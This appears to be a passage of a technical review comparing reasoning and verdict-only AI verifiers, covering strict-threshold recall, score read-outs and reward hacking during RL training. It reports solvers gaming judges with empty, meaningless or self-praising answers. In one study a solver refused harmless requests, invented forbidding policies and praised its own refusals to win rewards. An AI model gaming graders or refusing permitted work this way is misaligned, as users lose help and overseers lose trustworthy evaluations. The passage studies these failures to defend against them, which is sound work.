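| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Safety | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
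| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Safety | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned | Hallucination | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hallucination | 81.7% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 32.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Hallucination | 81.4% → 85.0% | 51.3% → 35.0% |

Across all the models, accuracy rose with reasoning in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but average recall at 1% false positives fell in all 19, by about 1 to 26 points. One of the exceptions on accuracy was the R1 distillation on safety, where both measures fell.

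The reasoning models did better at the strict threshold without reasoning despite the handicap of empty thinking tags, which makes the result more convincing.

In a service that screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are bad, the fine-tuned safety model would do as follows:

| Setting | Bad items caught | False alarms | Share of flagged items that are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning off, 1% false positives | 40 | 99 | 29% |
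| Reasoning on, 1% false positives | 14 | 99 | 12% |
| Reasoning on, default threshold of 0.5 | 77 | about 1,515 | 5% |

With the cap in place, both versions raise 99 false alarms, but the version that reasons misses 26 more bad items. Its better accuracy comes from the default threshold, where it flags 15.3% of harmless texts. Few services could accept that rate when bad items are rare.

Much of this gap came from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model caught 29.5% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 31.8% without. After Chegini and colleagues trained it on GuardReasoner, a safety dataset that includes written reasoning, recall fell to 13.8% with reasoning and rose to 40.0% without.

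The gap between the two modes usually narrows as the cap on false positives loosens. On safety, every model still does better without reasoning at a 5% cap, where the fine-tuned safety model catches 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without. On hallucination, QwQ-32B does about equally well in the two modes at 3% and better with reasoning at 5%.

### How confidence in a wrong verdict grows

Chegini and colleagues looked for the source of the extreme scores by cutting the trace off after each token and reading the label probabilities at that point. In one example, an untuned Llama-3-8B judged a harmless user prompt, and the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the trace to 99% by the end.

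They then averaged these curves over all the harmless items that the model ended up flagging. The average climbed steadily towards certainty on both tasks and for several models. Part of this climb comes from the selection, because items chosen for a final score above 0.5 will tend to show a rise. The distribution over all items is better evidence that reasoning polarises scores. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned safety model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for its wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, many more were between 0.3 and 0.7.

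Reasoning did not make false alarms more common overall. Untuned Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items without reasoning and 453 with it, because reasoning cleared 705 of the original false alarms and added 63 new ones. But the choice of a strict threshold depends more on how high the remaining false alarms score than on how many there are. If 2% of safe items score 0.999, an operator who can accept false alarms on only 1% of safe items has to set the threshold above 0.999, and the filter then misses every harmful item that scores below it.

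### Where reasoning wins at the strict threshold

On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 research, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%, and the R1 distillation's from 36.2% to 79.4%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the low false-alarm rate. With reasoning on, QwQ-32B flagged only 2.4% of faithful CovidQA answers at the default threshold, so there were few confident errors to push the strict threshold up. On PubMedQA, another biomedical set, it flagged 27.6% of faithful answers, and reasoning lowered its recall at 1% false positives from 54.0% to 23.6%.

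Reasoning doesn't always help a model that flags few faithful answers at the default threshold, though. The two fine-tuned Lynx models did worse with reasoning on CovidQA. Lynx-8B fell from 68.8% to 57.4%, although it flagged only 4.2% of faithful answers at the default threshold. Results on single sets are also noisy, because most of the hallucination sets have about 500 faithful answers or fewer, so about five answers or fewer determine where the 1% threshold falls.

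Two other sets are closer to checking a solution, because the model often has to count or calculate before it can judge the answer. DROP asks for this kind of reasoning over short passages, and FinanceBench asks about company reports. QwQ-32B's results were these:

| | DROP, off → on | FinanceBench, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 54.7% → 80.4% | 60.2% → 89.5% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 7.0% → 6.4% | 10.2% → 15.8% |
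| Recall at 5% false positives | 11.2% → 18.0% | 19.0% → 53.4% |

Without reasoning, the model does little better than guessing, so its confidence scores have no useful ranking that a trace could make worse. At a 1% false positive rate, both modes miss most of the bad answers, and at 5%, reasoning catches more of them on both sets. How much reasoning hurts therefore seems to depend on how well the model can judge without it. Reasoning hurts a lot on safety, where a direct answer is already about as accurate, and little or not at all where the verdict requires calculation.

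### Averaging, prompts and stated confidence

The simplest remedy is to score each item with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Suppose a harmless item scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.40 without, while a bad one scores 0.98 and 0.85. The reasoning scores alone rank the harmless item higher, but the averages, 0.70 and 0.92, correctly rank the bad item higher. Averaging helps because the two modes tend to make different mistakes, and an item needs high scores in both to reach the top.

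For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, averaging raised recall at 1% false positives to 79.2%, above either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues describe averaging as consistently matching or beating the better mode, but their safety results for ordinary models are less clear. Compared with no reasoning, averaging raised recall by less than 2 points for three of the five models and lowered it for the other two. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, reached 33.0% with averaging and 36.1% with no reasoning. A system that already writes a trace can still use averaging as a precaution with little extra compute, since the additional score takes only one pass over the input.

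Prompts can also improve recall at strict thresholds. The researchers told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, requiring 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction made less difference when the models didn't reason, but they still did better overall without reasoning.

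Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works poorly at strict thresholds. With the same prompt and two ways of reading the score, QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% false positives on safety was:

| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improves stated confidence but doesn't make it better than the label's probability. On several test sets, recall at strict thresholds was zero with stated confidence. The two kinds of score rank most items similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.8, so the problem is probably that models use only a few round numbers. If 3% of harmless texts share the highest confidence the model ever states for "unsafe", no threshold can flag just 1% of them, so the operator has to accept 3% or flag nothing.

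Stated confidence is also poorly calibrated. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, the average gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 13.9 points, compared with 9.3 points for the external verifier's score on the same answers.

### Strict thresholds for checking solutions

A trace helps accuracy more in solution checking than in safety and faithfulness judgements, and the correct verdict is usually clear-cut. Verdict-only verifiers also make confident errors when checking solutions, as the one in the cable-bill example did. Such errors help explain why Montgomery and colleagues' verdict-only verifier did worse than a plain vote in best-of-32 on mathematics. Best-of-N with a large pool, like a strict threshold, depends on the highest scores being reliable, but it compares solutions to the same problem, while a threshold compares solutions to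 different problems. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-N tests, trace verifiers did better than verdict-only ones, but they averaged 32 traces per solution, which makes scores less extreme. These results suggest that the Apple findings may not carry over to mathematics, but they don't measure recall at 1% false positives.

A developer can also train a trace verifier to give graded scores. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to compare two solutions in writing and then rate each from 0 to 10. The labels were only "correct" and "incorrect", and the researchers note that a reward based on squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. They converted a rating v into a probability that stays between 0.1 and 0.9, and rewarded its logarithm:

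p = 0.1 + 0.08v

reward = log p for a correct solution, log(1 − p) for a wrong one

A rating of 10 gives a reward of −0.11 if the solution is correct and −2.30 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 gives −0.69 either way. If a verifier estimates a 70% chance that a solution is correct, a rating of 7.5 gives it a higher expected reward than either extreme of the scale. After training, the model's ratings of correct and incorrect solutions to 2024 AIME problems were further apart and varied less than before.

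This reward gives a verifier no incentive to separate the solutions that a strict threshold has to tell apart, because a rating of 10 is the best choice whether the verifier is 91% or 99.9% sure. Garg and colleagues used the ratings for a less demanding task. Their system sampled two solutions and generated more only if the verifier rated both as incorrect. With Qwen3-32B as the solver, the system reached 77% on the 2025 AIME with three quarters of the tokens that self-consistency used.

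Even a verifier that ranks solutions well needs labelled examples to set its threshold. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, worked out how many, using solutions to GSM8K problems. The scores came from token probabilities and internal activations, not from written checks, but the counting applies to any score. The guarantee concerns the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which is different from the false positive rate. The minimum number of labelled solutions above the threshold, with no errors among them, is

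n ≥ ln(G/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

where α is the highest acceptable share of wrong solutions, δ is the risk that the guarantee fails, and G is the number of candidate thresholds. With δ at 10% and 20 candidates, n is 51 for a 10% error limit and 104 for a 5% limit. By the same formula, a 1% limit needs 528. If the accepted examples do contain errors, the number rises quickly. For a 10% limit, it is about 195 when 5% of them are wrong.

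A threshold may also fail on new problems. When Balaji applied thresholds set on one benchmark to others, the error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new benchmark was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

### Reading the whole distribution over scores

A developer can ask a judge for a score on a scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and use the probability of every possible score. Suppose the judge rates two responses from 1 to 5. For response A it gives 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, and for response B it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected values are 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B, which puts A ahead. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that taking only the most likely score discards all information about the shape of the distribution.

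*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean of a judge's score distribution with its most likely score. Across four judge models and several ways of asking for a judgment, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a 9-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean chose the better response in 72% of those ties.

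They also found direct evidence that a trace narrows the score distribution. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench, the standard deviation of its score distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 after a brief one. The spread shrank in all 12 reported comparisons, which covered GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely score. The explanation had thus removed information that only the mean reflects. But an explanation usually helped when the judge simply named the better of two responses. Without one, the small judge Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark. These were older models writing short explanations, so the accuracy results may not apply to reasoning-distilled models, which gain more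 from writing.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, applied the expected value to long agent tasks. Their verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, analysed two attempts at a command-line task and scored each on a 20-point scale. The scale used letters, so that each score was a single token:

score = Σ (g = 1 to 20) p(v_g) × φ(v_g)

Here v_g is a score token, p(v_g) is its probability, and φ(v_g) is the number it stands for. On Terminal-Bench, a set of such tasks, a judge that used only the most likely score gave both attempts the same score in 27% of pairs, while using the expected value produced no ties. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher, rose from 73.1% with one score token to 77.5% with 20.

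The researchers also had the verifier evaluate one pair of attempts 100 times:

| Read-out | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely score, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected value, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The finer read-out is better for a user who must choose one of the attempts. But the coarse judge never scored the wrong attempt higher, so a user who can treat a tie as "don't know" might prefer the coarse judge.

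Ties also complicate the accuracy figures. In another test, GPT-5.5 wrote the reasoning and a score from 1 to 10, and Gemini then read that reasoning and produced an expected value. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.1%, and ties fell from 10.9% to zero. A tie apparently counts as a miss. Breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 80.4%, so the whole gain may come from eliminating ties. But in the 100 repeated evaluations, breaking ties at random would bring the coarse judge to only 56, so the expected value did add information there.

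Kwok and colleagues used the method to select among solutions to AIME problems and reached 90.0%, compared with 83.3% for a judge that scored solutions one at a time and 86.0% for an earlier method that compared pairs. On HMMT competition problems, it only matched the earlier pairwise method, at 73.3%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from comparing solutions side by side. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that using the score distribution usually beat taking a single score, but that the best score range changed with the judge and the dataset, so a finer scale is not always better.

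### Averaging over several traces

Reading the distribution after one trace captures only the uncertainty that remains at that point, and capturing the rest takes several traces. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, averaging 16 evaluations raised pairwise accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. This gain probably overlaps with the one from the 20-point scale, since both series end at about the same figure. A single evaluation scored by expected value matched the ordinary judge averaged over 16 evaluations, so improving the read-out took much less compute than repeating the check.

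The number of traces also limits how finely the operator can adjust a strict threshold. If every trace ends with a score near 0 or 1, averaging four traces gives only about five distinct levels, and many harmless items may share the top one. More traces add levels, but a harmless item scored unsafe in nearly every trace stays at the top. Chegini and colleagues used one trace per item, so their results don't show how much of the lost recall came from an unlucky trace and how much from errors that more traces would repeat.

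## Which kind resists exploitation when it supplies the training reward

When a verifier supplies the training reward, the solver can learn to write mostly answers that trigger a mistake the verifier rarely made at first. Fixed rules like DeepSeek's lower the risk of this reward hacking, but they also reject correct answers in an unexpected form, so some developers add a model to catch those. Researchers disagree about whether that model should write out its reasoning or give only a verdict.

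### Why training finds a verifier's mistakes

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The solver answers each problem several times, the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and the verifier accepts one by mistake. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. A correct answer would have received the same advantage. If one of the eight had been correct and the verifier had rejected them all, every reward would be zero and the solver would learn nothing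 from that problem.

Wrong acceptances tend to do more harm than wrong rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared the two across four verifiers and found that harm rose 2.3 times as steeply with wrong acceptances.

It also matters whether the solver can cause the error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. Purely random errors mostly slow learning, by a factor of

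J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

With 10% false positives and 14% false negatives, J is 0.76, so the solver learns about three quarters as fast as with a perfect checker. But if the checker's errors depend on how an answer is worded, the solver can learn to trigger them. In one experiment in the survey, Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer containing a certain word. The solver's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. Accuracy did not collapse like this when the word worked only half the time.

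*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that hacking increased with the number of problems a trick worked on. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the solver, presumably because a trick learned on one problem could no longer spread to the others.

### What rule-based checkers miss

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often rule-based checks reject correct answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two solutions to each problem, giving 8,000 examples. GPT-4o labelled each example by comparing its final answer with the reference. Human annotators checked 1,000 labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

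When three rule-based checkers graded solutions from the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation, at least 99% of the answers they passed were correct. But the simplest checker, which mostly compares text, recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average and 78% on the hardest set. The other two can interpret mathematical notation and recognised 92 to 93%. A typical miss was an answer of 45° when the reference was π/4. The checkers missed a larger share of correct answers from stronger solvers, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. On a general-science set, the three checkers recognised only 35 to 58% of correct answers.

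Models handle such variation better than rules do. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested a rule-based checker and several models on 2,000 human-labelled examples. The checker was right on 83.6% of numerical answers and 72.0% of algebraic expressions, while Qwen3-32B was right on 97.6% and 94.0%. However, Yan and colleagues noticed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers, which is the more harmful error in training.

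### Adding a model after the rules

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods. The rules check every answer first, and a model rechecks only those the rules reject. The table shows the results on DeepscaleR, one of the four training sets, with the untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the model.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Model only | 97.9% | 77.4% |
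| Rules, then model | 98.6% | 96.8% |

The small model is a poor verifier on its own, partly because it overthinks simple cases, but the rules handle most of those first. The combination recovers correct answers that the rules missed, but it doesn't fix their wrong acceptances, because the model can overrule only rejections.

The researchers then used each system as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR. The solver's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% with the untrained distillation as the second check. Adding the second check increased the training time by 25.7%.

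### A better verifier that made a worse reward

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same distilled model as a trace verifier. They had it write checks of other models' answers, kept the checks whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of them. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

It failed as a training reward. After about 450 steps, the reward surged while GPT-4o's grades for the same solver's answers fell steeply. The best version of the solver, saved before the collapse, scored 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone. The same thing happened on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, the solver reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with rules alone. After training on the general-science set, the solver scored 35.9% on a GPQA test, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

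The solver had mostly learned to submit either almost nothing or long meaningless text. In one case the reference answer was 0.3 and the solver submitted a stray symbol. The verifier's trace was orderly, but it wrongly described the submission as a set containing the number 0.3. The verifier then wrote that such a set is equivalent to the number and accepted the submission.

The researchers tested this weakness directly by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of deceptive or meaningless answer and counting how often each verifier accepted them. Fine-tuning had raised the distilled model's average acceptance rate from 12.3% to 18.8%. The rate for answers that open with a confident claim to be correct rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The rate for meaningless text fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the solver still used it to fool the fine-tuned model.

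They also tested two verifiers from other developers: xVerify, which gives only a verdict, and general-verifier, which writes a trace. The table compares all the second checks. Precision and recall are averaged over the four training sets and cover only answers that the rules had rejected. The last three columns describe training on DeepscaleR.

| Second check | Output | Precision / recall | Deceptive answers accepted | AIME 2024 | Six-benchmark average | Hacking seen |
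| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (rules only) | – | – | – | 15.3% | 55.0% | No |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, untrained | Trace | 0.68 / 0.49 | 12.3% | 20.4% | 57.3% | No |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, fine-tuned | Trace | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.8% | 17.8% | 55.6% | Yes |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Trace | 0.90 / 0.86 | 7.7% | 18.4% | 57.0% | No |
| xVerify-3B | Verdict only | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.4% | 21.7% | not reported | No |

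With xVerify-3B, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grades through 550 steps, well past the point where the fine-tuned distillation failed. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend verdict-only verifiers when a training system needs a model. They argue that these verifiers write no trace for text in the solver's answer to steer before the verdict, and that training only on right and wrong labels may teach a verifier to ignore irrelevant wording.

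### Why the trace may not be to blame

No two verifiers in this experiment differ only in whether they write a trace. xVerify-3B has twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned distillation, and its developers trained it on different data. xVerify-0.5B, which is smaller than both, accepted only 0.1% of the deceptive answers, so size probably doesn't explain the difference, but the training data could.

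General-verifier is the strongest evidence against the idea that writing a trace makes a verifier exploitable. It writes a trace, had the best precision and recall of all the models, and showed no hacking on any of the three training sets. It raised the solver's average to 60.6% on Skywork-OR1 and to 45.0% on the science test, both the best results. The xVerify run has only AIME scores, and its 1.3-point lead over the untrained distillation is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam.

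The fine-tuned and untrained distillations also had different prompts. The untrained model received only the reference answer and the candidate's answer, with an instruction to reject nonsense. The fine-tuned model also received the question, and its prompt did not mention nonsense. Some of the extra vulnerability may therefore come from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning.

Longer traces don't consistently make a model easier to fool. The R1 distillations write longer traces than the ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The distillations accepted about twice as many deceptive answers at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but slightly fewer at 14 and 32 billion.

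One training run without hacking is also only weak evidence that a verifier is safe. The untrained distillation accepted more deceptive answers than general-verifier did, but the solver exploited neither. Huang and colleagues suspect their solver was too weak to find the untrained distillation's flaws, in which case a stronger one might find them.

### Why ByteDance preferred a verifier that reasons

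*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on its reasoning model of that name, recommends the opposite. The company built two verifiers that compare an answer with a reference. Seed-Verifier replies only "YES" or "NO". Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons first, and ByteDance trained it with reinforcement learning alongside ordinary mathematics problems.

On 456 human-labelled cases, Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%, or about 79 errors against 3. But ByteDance chose these cases because Seed-Verifier gave unstable verdicts on them, so the comparison was bound to favour Seed-Thinking-Verifier. The gap was much smaller on the examples used in training, where Seed-Verifier's accuracy was above 98% and Seed-Thinking-Verifier's above 99%.

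Writing out a trace can help in the unstable cases. Seed-Verifier sometimes accepted 524,288 as equal to 2¹⁹ and sometimes rejected it, and a model can settle this by working out the power. ByteDance also says that detailed reasoning makes reward hacking harder, but it reports no measurement of hacking with either verifier. Its figures support the claim that a trace improves accuracy, but Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model shows that better accuracy does not guarantee resistance to hacking.

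### Verdict-only judges that accept empty answers

A judge that gives only a verdict can still be exploited. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference and replied only "YES" or "NO". The solver's answers shrank to stock introductory phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them.

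The researchers then gave judges ten responses that contained no answer, only punctuation, blank space or a stock opening. On average across five test sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them, Llama-3-70B 80.6% and GPT-4o 14.6%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons privately before it replies, accepted 6.0%.

They also tested two of the models with traces, taking a majority vote over five traces. The weights stay the same, so this tests the effect of the trace more directly than the comparison with xVerify, although it also adds voting. The figures are the share of empty responses accepted, first with a verdict only and then with traces.

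| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% → 5.3% | 9.0% → 34.6% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 34.5% | 15.2% → 23.9% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 95.5% | 12.8% → 87.6% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 81.0% | 22.1% → 51.6% |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 54.0% → 38.1% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Average | 66.8% → 50.9% | 12.6% → 40.4% |

Traces helped the large model on average and hurt the small one badly. A likely explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself, gets the reference answer, and overlooks that the response contains no answer. A trace gives it more room to solve the problem, and the small model can solve most GSM8K problems but few AIME ones. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt cut the large model's rate without traces from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, whose answers are less clear-cut, the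 rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

General-verifier looked less safe in the same tests than it did in Huang and colleagues' training runs. It accepted 9.7% of the empty responses on average, but it accepted one stock opening on 87% of the AIME problems.

Zhao and colleagues addressed this weakness by adding training data. They took 160,000 judged answers that an earlier project had used to train a verdict-only verifier and added 20,000 model-written solutions cut off after the first sentence, all labelled "NO". After fine-tuning on the combined set, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 0.1% of empty responses and was about as accurate on ordinary answers as the earlier verifier. The model had accepted 12.6% of empty responses before fine-tuning, while the earlier verifier, trained from the same base model without the 20,000 additions, accepted 1.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come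 from ordinary verdict training. The additions seem mainly to have removed the remaining weak spots, lowering the worst acceptance rate for any input from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The researchers did not use the repaired verifiers as a reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, a later experiment, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), tested a similar repair in training. With an unrepaired judge that gave only binary verdicts, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. With a judge fine-tuned on inputs known to fool it, no runs collapsed in this way, and the average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42. But a new search found inputs that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

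### A matched comparison without reference answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale made the most closely matched comparison of the two kinds in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored replies to everyday requests from 0 to 9. Some judges learned to give only the score. Others learned to reproduce the stronger judge's reasoning before further training with reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three different solvers, and gpt-oss-120b independently scored the results.

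Every solver trained with a score-only judge eventually hacked it, whether the judge had 1.7 or 14 billion parameters. The solver's scores from its own judge rose towards the maximum, while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both sets of scores kept rising, which at first seems to strongly favour writing out the check.

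However, when the researchers inspected more than 100 replies from a Llama-3.1-8B solver trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it was refusing harmless requests, inventing policies that forbade them, and praising its own refusals. This tactic also fooled gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn of it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge on a public creative-writing benchmark, where the solver won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

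The trace judges had thus led the solver to a trick that also worked on stronger judges. Training the judges to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning seems to have been essential to this. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the solvers fooled only the judge they trained with, as they had with score-only judges. Solvers also got higher scores from gpt-oss-120b when their judges reasoned for longer, across judges whose traces averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. A distilled judge may inherit its teacher's blind spots along with its reasoning, so the teacher can't reliably detect the hacking.

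Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict these results. A 14-billion-parameter score-only judge given written criteria agreed with it slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect), but solvers still hacked it in the usual way. Running the reasoning judges took 32 graphics cards, the same number as training the solver.

These judges had no reference answers and were scoring matters of preference. A mathematics verifier with a reference answer has a much narrower task, and a program can often test the solver separately on problems with known answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about open-ended writing than about the setting in which Huang and colleagues recommend a verdict-only verifier.

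### Reducing the risk

Rule-based checkers remain the safest source of reward when they recognise nearly all correct answers. When they miss more, a second check by a model can help, but a more accurate verifier does not always improve the trained solver much. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the solver by only 0.8 points.

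Developers can test a verifier on empty, meaningless and self-praising answers before using it to supply the training reward, since ordinary accuracy tests contain few of them. If the verifier fails, they can add such answers to its training data as negative examples. They can also remove the question from its prompt when the reference answer is a short mathematical one. These steps apply to both kinds of verifier, but most of the evidence for the repairs comes from verdict-only ones.

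Testing has to continue during training because the solver's answers change. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that a reference-free verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the solvers got stronger. Huang and colleagues detected the hacking by having GPT-4o regrade 1,000 answers at each checkpoint. For open-ended tasks, Liu and colleagues' results suggest also using human readers, or at least a judge that did not supply the verifier's training traces, although even GPT-4.1 failed to detect the trick in their case.

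Occasional rewards from a trusted checker give only limited protection against hacking. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough when hacking had only stalled the solver's progress. When hacking had caused a collapse, they needed the perfect checker at every second step, and even then the solver kept producing the trigger.

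## Whether the trace gives the real reasons for the verdict

If a trace names a faulty step, a reviewer can look there first and the solver can try to repair it. How much that helps depends on whether the verdict is right, whether the named error is real, and whether that error led the model to its verdict. Any one of these can be true without the others.

In the cable-bill example, the "No" was correct and the trace named a real error. The ice-cream trace also ended in a correct "No", but it gave two different numbers as the right answer, and a solver using it for a repair would have had to choose between them. Even for the cable bill, we can't tell from the text alone whether the model rejected the solution because of the $8 price.

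### Correct scores with invented errors

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer for a program to compare. The verifier lists the problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored the first training proofs on the same scale, and the verifier earned more reward the closer it came to their scores:

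score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case, a verifier that gives it 0.5 because of an error that doesn't exist still earns the full reward of 1.

A second model, the meta-verifier, addresses this by checking whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. It learned to predict the grades that experts gave to a set of the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so an analysis graded 0 received no reward even if its score was right. On held-out proofs, the average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. A verifier's reasons can therefore improve considerably without changing the usual accuracy figures.

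The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the grades that measured the improvement, so some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. New grades from experts would be better evidence.

Invented errors matter in this system because the solver uses the analyses to revise proofs. In its most intensive search, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferring those that report problems, and writes a revised proof from each pair. Shao and colleagues also found that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. They used this to label new proofs automatically, counting an analysis against a proof only if most of the meta-verifier's assessments confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced human labelling entirely.

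### How often correct verdicts have wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured this for judges that compare two responses. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons for each pair, then graded whether a judge's explanation covered the decisive point. For HelpSteer3, a set of pairs with human reviews, it based the reference reasons on those reviews. These are some of the results on that set:

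| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2% | 50.7% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct → thinking version | 72.8% → 72.5% | 44.8% → 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat → thinking | 75.9% → 77.5% | 24.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5, chat → thinking | 77.5% → 76.0% | 20.5% → 11.7% |

All these judges reach the correct verdict about three quarters of the time, but the quality of their reasons varies widely. Longer reasoning usually helped, but it did not help DeepSeek-V3.2 on any of the three test sets. The two judges with the worst reasons, RRM-32B and RM-R1-DS-32B, were both trained from the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation. Starting from a reasoning-distilled model therefore does not guarantee sound reasons, though the judges' later training may be responsible for the poor ones.

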